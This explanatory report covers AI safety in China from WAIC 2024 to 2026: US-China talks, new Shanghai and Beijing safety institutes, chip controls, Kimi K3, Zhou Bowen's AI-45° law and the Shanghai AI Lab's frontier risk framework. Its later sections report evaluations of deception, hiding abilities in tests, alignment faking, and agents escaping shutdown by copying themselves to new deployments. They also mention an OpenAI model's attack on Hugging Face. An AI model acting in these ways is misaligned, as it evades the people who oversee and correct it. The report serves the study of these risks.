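Sheehan (2026) develops this idea in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each government would make AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. Talks would help each side learn methods from the other and make it less likely to assume that its rival was ignoring safety in order to win. Sheehan does not think this requires trust. Officials can often tell in talks whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, even though they cannot verify promises that way.

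The exchange itself is risky because some techniques for testing a harmful ability also help build it. Sheehan would share even with an adversary a method that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, but would hold back methods with a worse ratio of safety gains to capability gains.

The proposal's main weakness is that it does not end the race between the two countries. If competition pushes both to cut corners, comparing methods may not stop either of them, and Sheehan concedes that the approach might not be enough. Export controls on chips are another difficulty. Sheehan wants the United States to walk away if China offers safety measures only in return for looser controls. But developers at WAIC 2026 told Alvin Wang Graylin, of the Asia Society, that the controls leave them with less computing power for safety tests. The argument serves their interests, but it also means that Chinese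 participants will probably raise chips in any serious talks about testing.

Other speakers had larger plans. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted the UN to set up a central AI office. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of a Canadian governance institute, proposed a framework convention, in which countries would first agree on principles and then negotiate protocols on specific problems. Cass-Beggs also warned that people were probably underestimating the pace of AI development, and developments in the two years since have supported that warning.

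### A new laboratory

On 8 July, two days after the closing ceremony, several departments of the Shanghai city government set up the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* identifies its two partners as the governance research centre of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a city centre that tests and certifies information security. Pairing policy researchers with testers was sensible given what the forum's speakers had said about testing. On 3 September, Beijing's city government set up its own institute under Zeng Yi, with Wei Kai as deputy director.

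Neither city's institution became a national regulator for frontier models. In 2026 Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin, described a network of Chinese laboratories, standards bodies and institutes that share the work. Triolo thought the Shanghai AI Laboratory was perhaps the most technically capable of them at evaluating models, but he saw little public evidence that it could legally demand access to another developer's model before release.

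### The exhibition

Chinese companies that sell AI models were in the exhibition halls, but Concordia AI's account of its forum lists no speakers from any of them. Sheehan noted in his August article that China's leading AI companies, unlike their American counterparts, had published relatively little safety research, and that most of the Chinese work came from universities.

The 500-odd companies brought more than 1,500 exhibits, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024). The organisers' figure of 300,000 visitors may count people who came on several days more than once, because Shine's *Record 300,000 visitors attend World AI Conference* (2024) describes it as the number of visits to the site by 2pm on Saturday 6 July. The city also announced 24 industrial projects worth over 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion) and expected purchases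 of another 15 billion yuan. These were plans and agreements, and the money had not necessarily been paid.

Liu (2024) reports in *AI Firms Parade Nearly 100 LLMs at China's Bigger-Than-Ever WAIC* that companies showed almost 100 large language models, compared with about 30 the year before. SenseTime, best known for facial recognition, launched SenseNova 5.5, which it said rivalled GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. A Shanghai industry association released an AI assistant for visitors to the conference. When a Xinmin reporter asked it for a route from the press centre to the humanoid robots, it planned one with a list of stands.

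Eighteen Chinese humanoid robots greeted visitors, according to The Wire China (2024). One was Qinglong, or Healthy Loong in English, which a new state-backed robotics centre in Shanghai unveiled on 4 July. *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub* (Jin and Qian, 2024) calls it China's first full-size, general-purpose humanoid with an open-source design. The centre hoped that sharing the design would cut other companies' development costs. Visitors also queued to see Tesla's second-generation Optimus, which the company kept behind glass.

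Sixth Tone's *At Shanghai AI Expo, Humanoid Robots Turn Heads, Bake Bread* describes a small market for humanoid robots. Most cost between 500,000 and 1 million yuan, and Xu Bin, the head of the centre that made Qinglong, thought sales would rise sharply at about 200,000. Tesla had built only five or six Optimus robots. UBTech, a Chinese competitor, had sold ten of its Walker humanoids before it listed on the stock exchange. Many customers bought humanoids for tests or research rather than for work.

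An executive at the start-up Dataa Robotics, whose robot could bake bread, told Sixth Tone that large-scale commercial use might be three years away. The industry has grown a good deal since then, with more than 200 robotics companies exhibiting in 2026. Graylin reports that one of them, Unitree, made between 5,000 and 10,000 full humanoids in 2025. Workers still did about 80% of Unitree's assembly by hand.

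The organisers also published guidelines for humanoid robots at a side session. The guidelines contain 30 rules in six sections and emphasise safety and human rights.

### Scarce chips and the OpenAI cut-off

Executives spoke openly about the effect of American export controls. Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei's cloud business, acknowledged that China was short of computing power (Quartz, 2024), but he rejected the conclusion that it therefore could not lead in AI. Huawei had a commercial reason for saying so, because it made the Ascend 910B, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's processors, and was reportedly struggling to produce more of the chips.

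Chinese developers were also about to lose access to a leading American supplier of AI models. OpenAI had never officially offered its services in mainland China or Hong Kong. But as Wency Chen of the South China Morning Post explained, developers there used proxies and foreign servers to reach its application programming interface (API), which lets other software use its models. In June, OpenAI warned them that it would block this traffic from 9 July, three days after the conference's closing ceremony. The company gave no specific reason, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

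Chinese companies saw an opportunity to win over OpenAI's users. SenseTime offered new customers 50 million free tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, and promised staff to help them switch from OpenAI at no charge, according to Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China*. China Daily's *US firm's AI tech ban set to inspire homegrown innovation* describes similar offers from several competitors.

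In *OpenAI's cut of China's access to its API service* (2024), developers and users who spoke to the state-run Global Times mostly expected little effect on the domestic industry. They may have been right about the industry as a whole, but the rush to win over OpenAI's customers suggests there were enough of these customers to be worth competing for.

### Kimi K3

By WAIC 2026, Chinese models were close to the frontier. Just before the conference, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ranked first on a leaderboard for front-end web programming, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, though ANI's *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026) notes that it still trailed an OpenAI model.

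The launch caused alarm in Washington. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the Chinese gains "concerning", and *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes an argument in the United States over whether to ban Chinese open models. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and trained K3 on the output of American models; Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

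K3 only partly supports Zhang Ping'an's optimism. At the 2026 conference, Huawei showed a system that links up to 8,192 of its processors to make up for their individual weakness. But practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were still about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that Chinese developers trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia hardware abroad.

The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips targeted this arrangement. That same week, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The company usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation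 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

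## Zhou Bowen's AI-45° law

At the 2024 conference's plenary session on 4 July, Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a general rule for how fast AI safety should advance (reported by Gao and colleagues in the Xinmin Evening News). He also took part in Concordia AI's forum the next day. The rule's Chinese name means roughly "45-degree law of balance". Zhou would like developers to follow the rule, but it is not legally binding.

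Zhou showed a chart with AI's capability on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical axis. Capability was growing exponentially. In safety, he saw scattered techniques, such as red-teaming, content labels and guardrails, which developers mostly applied after building a model. He said this imbalance made AI development "lame". He blamed unequal investment, because work on capability was more systematic and had more talented people, more computing power and a stronger commercial motive.

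Zhou wanted AI to advance roughly along a 45-degree line between the two axes over the long run. Developers could stray from the line for a while, but they should not stay below it for long, because safety would trail capability, or above it for long, because that would hold back development and industrial use. In the same speech, he said he sought an approach that put safety first, which is hard to reconcile with a line that treats both kinds of imbalance alike.

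### The position paper

In December 2024 Zhou and three colleagues set out the idea at length in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu et al., 2024). They replaced "lame" with "crippled AI" and argued that capability and safety should ideally improve "at the same rate". They added that keeping strictly to the line was "not mandatory" and that developers could deviate from it "within a defined range", but did not define the range.

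Yang and colleagues placed the red lines in the lower right of the chart, where capability is high, safety is low, and the outcomes would be catastrophic and irreversible. They took their examples from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Participants there had named five red lines: AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, helps people develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks, or deceives. Yang and colleagues expected such dangers to multiply as AI approached human-level intelligence.

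The yellow line is an early warning before the red region. A model below it would need only basic testing, and one above it stricter safeguards. Yang and colleagues meant this to extend policies such as Anthropic's, under which a company adds safeguards as its models become more capable. They described the yellow line as a threshold of capability alone, although a model's position on the chart also depends on safety. The yellow line is therefore much easier to use than the 45-degree line, since a tester only has to find out whether a model can do something dangerous.

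### The Causal Ladder

The laboratory proposed a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI" to give engineers something to build. It draws on the work of Judea Pearl, an American computer scientist who sorted questions about cause and effect onto three rungs. The lowest rung, association, covers which things occur together. The second, intervention, covers what happens if somebody changes something. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

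The laboratory's first layer, approximate alignment, corresponds to association. Developers fit a model to examples of human values, for instance by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on questions paired with good answers. The model learns which answers go with which questions.

The second layer, the intervenable layer, corresponds to intervention. Here people should be able to follow a model's reasoning and change it while the model runs. One method is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers alter a feature or weight in the network and watch how the model's behaviour changes.

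The third layer, called the reflectable layer, corresponds to counterfactuals. A system at this level would examine and correct its own decisions. It might use a world model, an internal representation of its surroundings, to compare the likely effects of different actions.

In his speech, Zhou said most existing techniques belonged to the first layer and a few to the second. By December, Yang and colleagues had placed o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at the lower end of the third layer because it checked policy and safety to some extent as it reasoned.

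The parallel with Pearl is fairly loose, and the ladder is more useful for sorting safety techniques than as a theory of causation. Pearl ranked the questions that a reasoner can answer, but in the laboratory's second layer the researchers are often the ones who intervene, and a model can be easy to alter even if it does not understand causes. The second layer also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has a lot in common with the first layer because it trains a model towards answers that people prefer.

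Yang and colleagues also defined five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy, and collaboration with people and other AI systems. They placed models such as Llama and Qwen at the first level and o1-preview at the second. They left testing the whole scheme to later work.

### A worked example

The main objection to the law is that it needs a common scale for capability and safety, which Yang and colleagues do not supply. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose that over four generations of a model, capability goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 points, while safety goes from 1 to 2, 3 and 4. The table gives the angle of a line drawn from the chart's origin to each model, and the last column gives the angle if every point of safety counts as two.

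| Generation | Capability | Safety | Angle | Angle with safety points doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 45° | 63° |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 45° | 63° |
| Third | 4 | 3 | 37° | 56° |
| Fourth | 8 | 4 | 27° | 45° |

On the first scale, the developers started in balance and then let safety fall behind. On the second, they were too cautious for three generations and reached perfect balance in the fourth. Both descriptions are of the same models, so without a reason to prefer one scale, nobody can say whether the developers have broken the AI-45° law.

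A defender could avoid part of this problem by comparing percentage growth. In the example, capability doubles with every generation, while safety doubles once, then grows by half, then by a third. These percentages stay the same if each safety point counts double, so safety falls behind from the third generation onwards on either scale. This is probably the most charitable reading of "at the same rate", and it fits Zhou's remark that capability grows exponentially.

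It still requires a safety score on which "twice as safe" has a clear meaning. If a model used to refuse 96% of dangerous requests and now refuses 98%, its refusal rate has risen by about 2%, but its failures have fallen by half. Either number could go on the chart, and they give very different rates of progress.

### What should be equal

"Balance" could mean that safety and capability reach equal levels, improve at equal rates, or receive equal investment. Zhou's warning against staying above or below the line suggests equal levels, the position paper mentions rates, and his complaint about lameness is largely about investment.

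A developer can meet one of these standards and fail another. In the last column of the table, the fourth generation has equal levels, at eight points each, but capability has just gained four points and safety only two. Investment is the easiest to measure, since one can count money, staff and processors. But equal spending need not produce equal progress, and hardly anyone is asking for equal spending. Some speakers at Concordia AI's forum wanted one third of research effort to go to safety, which would still leave twice as much for everything else.

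Matching safety to capability may also be too little. An error rate that is acceptable in a model that recommends restaurants would be intolerable in one that could help design a pathogen. If possible harm grows faster than capability, the safety a model needs will rise above the 45-degree line, and a developer who stays on the line will take increasing risks. Zhou's concern about excessive caution makes more sense for systems that can do little damage, such as a chess program. Developers who are too careful can also usually catch up later, whereas too little caution could lead to the irreversible outcomes by which Yang and colleagues define the red lines.

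Yang and colleagues call the law a "guiding principle", not a formula, and rely on thresholds to make it practical. A tester could set a low threshold for help with biological weapons and a high one for bad restaurant tips without putting both on one scale, which answers most of the objection. But once testers have a threshold for each danger, they no longer need the 45-degree line to decide whether a model is safe enough. The remaining argument is that safety research has fallen behind and deserves more money and people, which does not depend on the exact angle.

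### The risk framework

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework built on such thresholds. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks (AI45Lab, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, web page). The laboratory published its first test results the same month in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025).

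To set a threshold, the testers consider where people would deploy a model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. For example, a criminal group (the threat) might use a model that can write attack software (the ability) and has access to the internet (the setting). A red line is now an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to it. These lines resemble the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had planned to draft.

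The lines divide models into three zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone as usual and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control.

The laboratory tested 18 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It found none in the red zone.

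| Risk area | What the testers looked for | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles and attacking systems autonomously | No model past the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, failure to refuse, help with laboratory problems | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models | Most models in the yellow zone |
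| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, hiding abilities in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing aligned while pursuing another objective | No model past the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Groups of AI agents committing fraud | No zone assigned |

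The testers also measured general capability, the horizontal axis of Zhou's chart, on 12 benchmarks. They rated safety separately in each area, and the same model could be green in one and yellow in another. Newer models scored gradually worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. If that trend is real, safety in those areas was declining, which is a worse problem than the slow improvement Zhou had complained about.

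The yellow zone's call for "controlled deployment" is hard to take literally. Most of the 18 models were in the zone for persuasion, and 13 of the 18 were open models that anyone could download, so at least some of the models that needed controlled deployment were already beyond anyone's control. In November 2026, Concordia AI addressed open models separately with Z.AI, which had signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

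The laboratory develops its own models, called Intern, but did not include them among the 18. Its other safety work is harder to judge from outside. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes students testing models with trick questions, such as a request to describe the nonexistent "Azkaban Desert" in central Africa. It reports that the laboratory has safety-tested nearly 100 models and that more than 200 companies in Shanghai have received training. The article is promotional. It describes a broad international consensus behind ideas such as the law but names no foreign government or developer that has adopted it.

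### Version 1.5

The laboratory updated five of the seven areas in February 2026, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) added newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and tested ways to reduce the risks. It still described the AI-45° law as its philosophical anchor.

Their new test of self-replication used 21 variants of the older models. Each model ran as an agent providing a service on a cluster of servers, while an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service. To pass, the agent had to set up a new, separate deployment that the process did not affect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed in 70% of its runs, or 40% when it reasoned at length first, and DeepSeek-V3 passed in 50%. Fourteen of the 21 variants never passed. Many variants kept adding copies to the deployment that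 was being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Flash made too many copies in 80% of its runs and passed in only 20%.

Liu and colleagues interpret the successful escapes as self-preservation. But they had told the agents to keep the service running and to take "appropriate measures" if copies disappeared, so creating a new deployment was a sensible way to follow those instructions. The results are good evidence that some agents can escape a shutdown by copying themselves, but weak evidence that they would try to without such instructions.

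An earlier version of the experiment is more relevant to Zhou's chart. Larger models in the same family tended to replicate more, but some highly capable models stayed within their limits while others of similar ability did not. Liu and colleagues concluded that capability alone does not determine the risk, which is a good reason to measure safety separately from capability.

In other experiments, models could become dishonest in unrelated subjects when between 1% and 5% of their training data was flawed. Agents that built up their own memories and tools picked up unsafe shortcuts, and reminders in their instructions gave only superficial protection. A more hopeful experiment set attacking and defending AI systems against each other, which raised the success rate in repairing software vulnerabilities by more than 30%.

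Liu and colleagues considered current risks "manageable" overall. They rated the risk of advanced autonomous cyberattacks as low because models had limited success in the harder hacking scenarios. The OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face only five months later made that rating look too low.

### Zhou's figures in 2026

By the 2026 conference, Zhou preferred to explain the law by comparing development and safety to climbing a mountain, where every step up needs a safe foothold. He told Fan and Jiang (2026), in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, that this replaced an older view of the two as a tug-of-war. The comparison is stricter than the chart in one way, because a climber tests the foothold before putting weight on it, whereas the chart allowed capability to get ahead of safety for a time. Zhou also compared AI to a tiger cub that looks sweet when small but may turn on people once grown.

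In an interview with National Business Daily published on 17 July, Zhou said that the usable share of AI-written code had risen from under 5% to over 88% in a year and a half (Huang, 2026, *WAIC大咖说*). He used the same figures that day in a speech to the conference's science forum (China National Radio, 2026, *周伯文WAIC主旨演讲*).

Zhou contrasted this progress with AI's record in science. On a benchmark of complete research projects, which China National Radio attributes to the Allen Institute, the best models had finished about 3% of the tasks, with almost no change in 18 months. His laboratory had also built a test with 100 scientists from ten fields, and he told Huang that most of the best models scored no more than 50 points. The 88% and the 3% both measure capability, so neither can go on the vertical axis of his 2024 chart, which represents safety.

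Zhou had a reason to stress how far AI still had to go in science, because he was launching a research platform meant to close the gap. A group at Tsinghua University had already used it to find a protein variant that worked 77% better than the best one previously reported in *Nature*. The 3% figure also dates from July 2026, and AI benchmark scores can change quickly, as they have in coding.

He attributed the difference between coding and science to feedback. A programmer can check code in seconds, while an experiment may take months and usually fails. Feedback is probably slow in much safety research too, since a developer may learn only long after release that a model deceives its users.

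Other speakers at the forum did assess safety, though without numbers. Long and Wang (2026) report in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* that Gao Xinbo, the president of Xidian University, thought patches and guardrails no longer worked, because a model that can reason, plan and use tools can also find the gaps in them. Xiong Hui, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus, said most safety work still relied on laws and penalties. He thought researchers were a long way from algorithms that make harmful behaviour impossible, or from AI whose values match people's.
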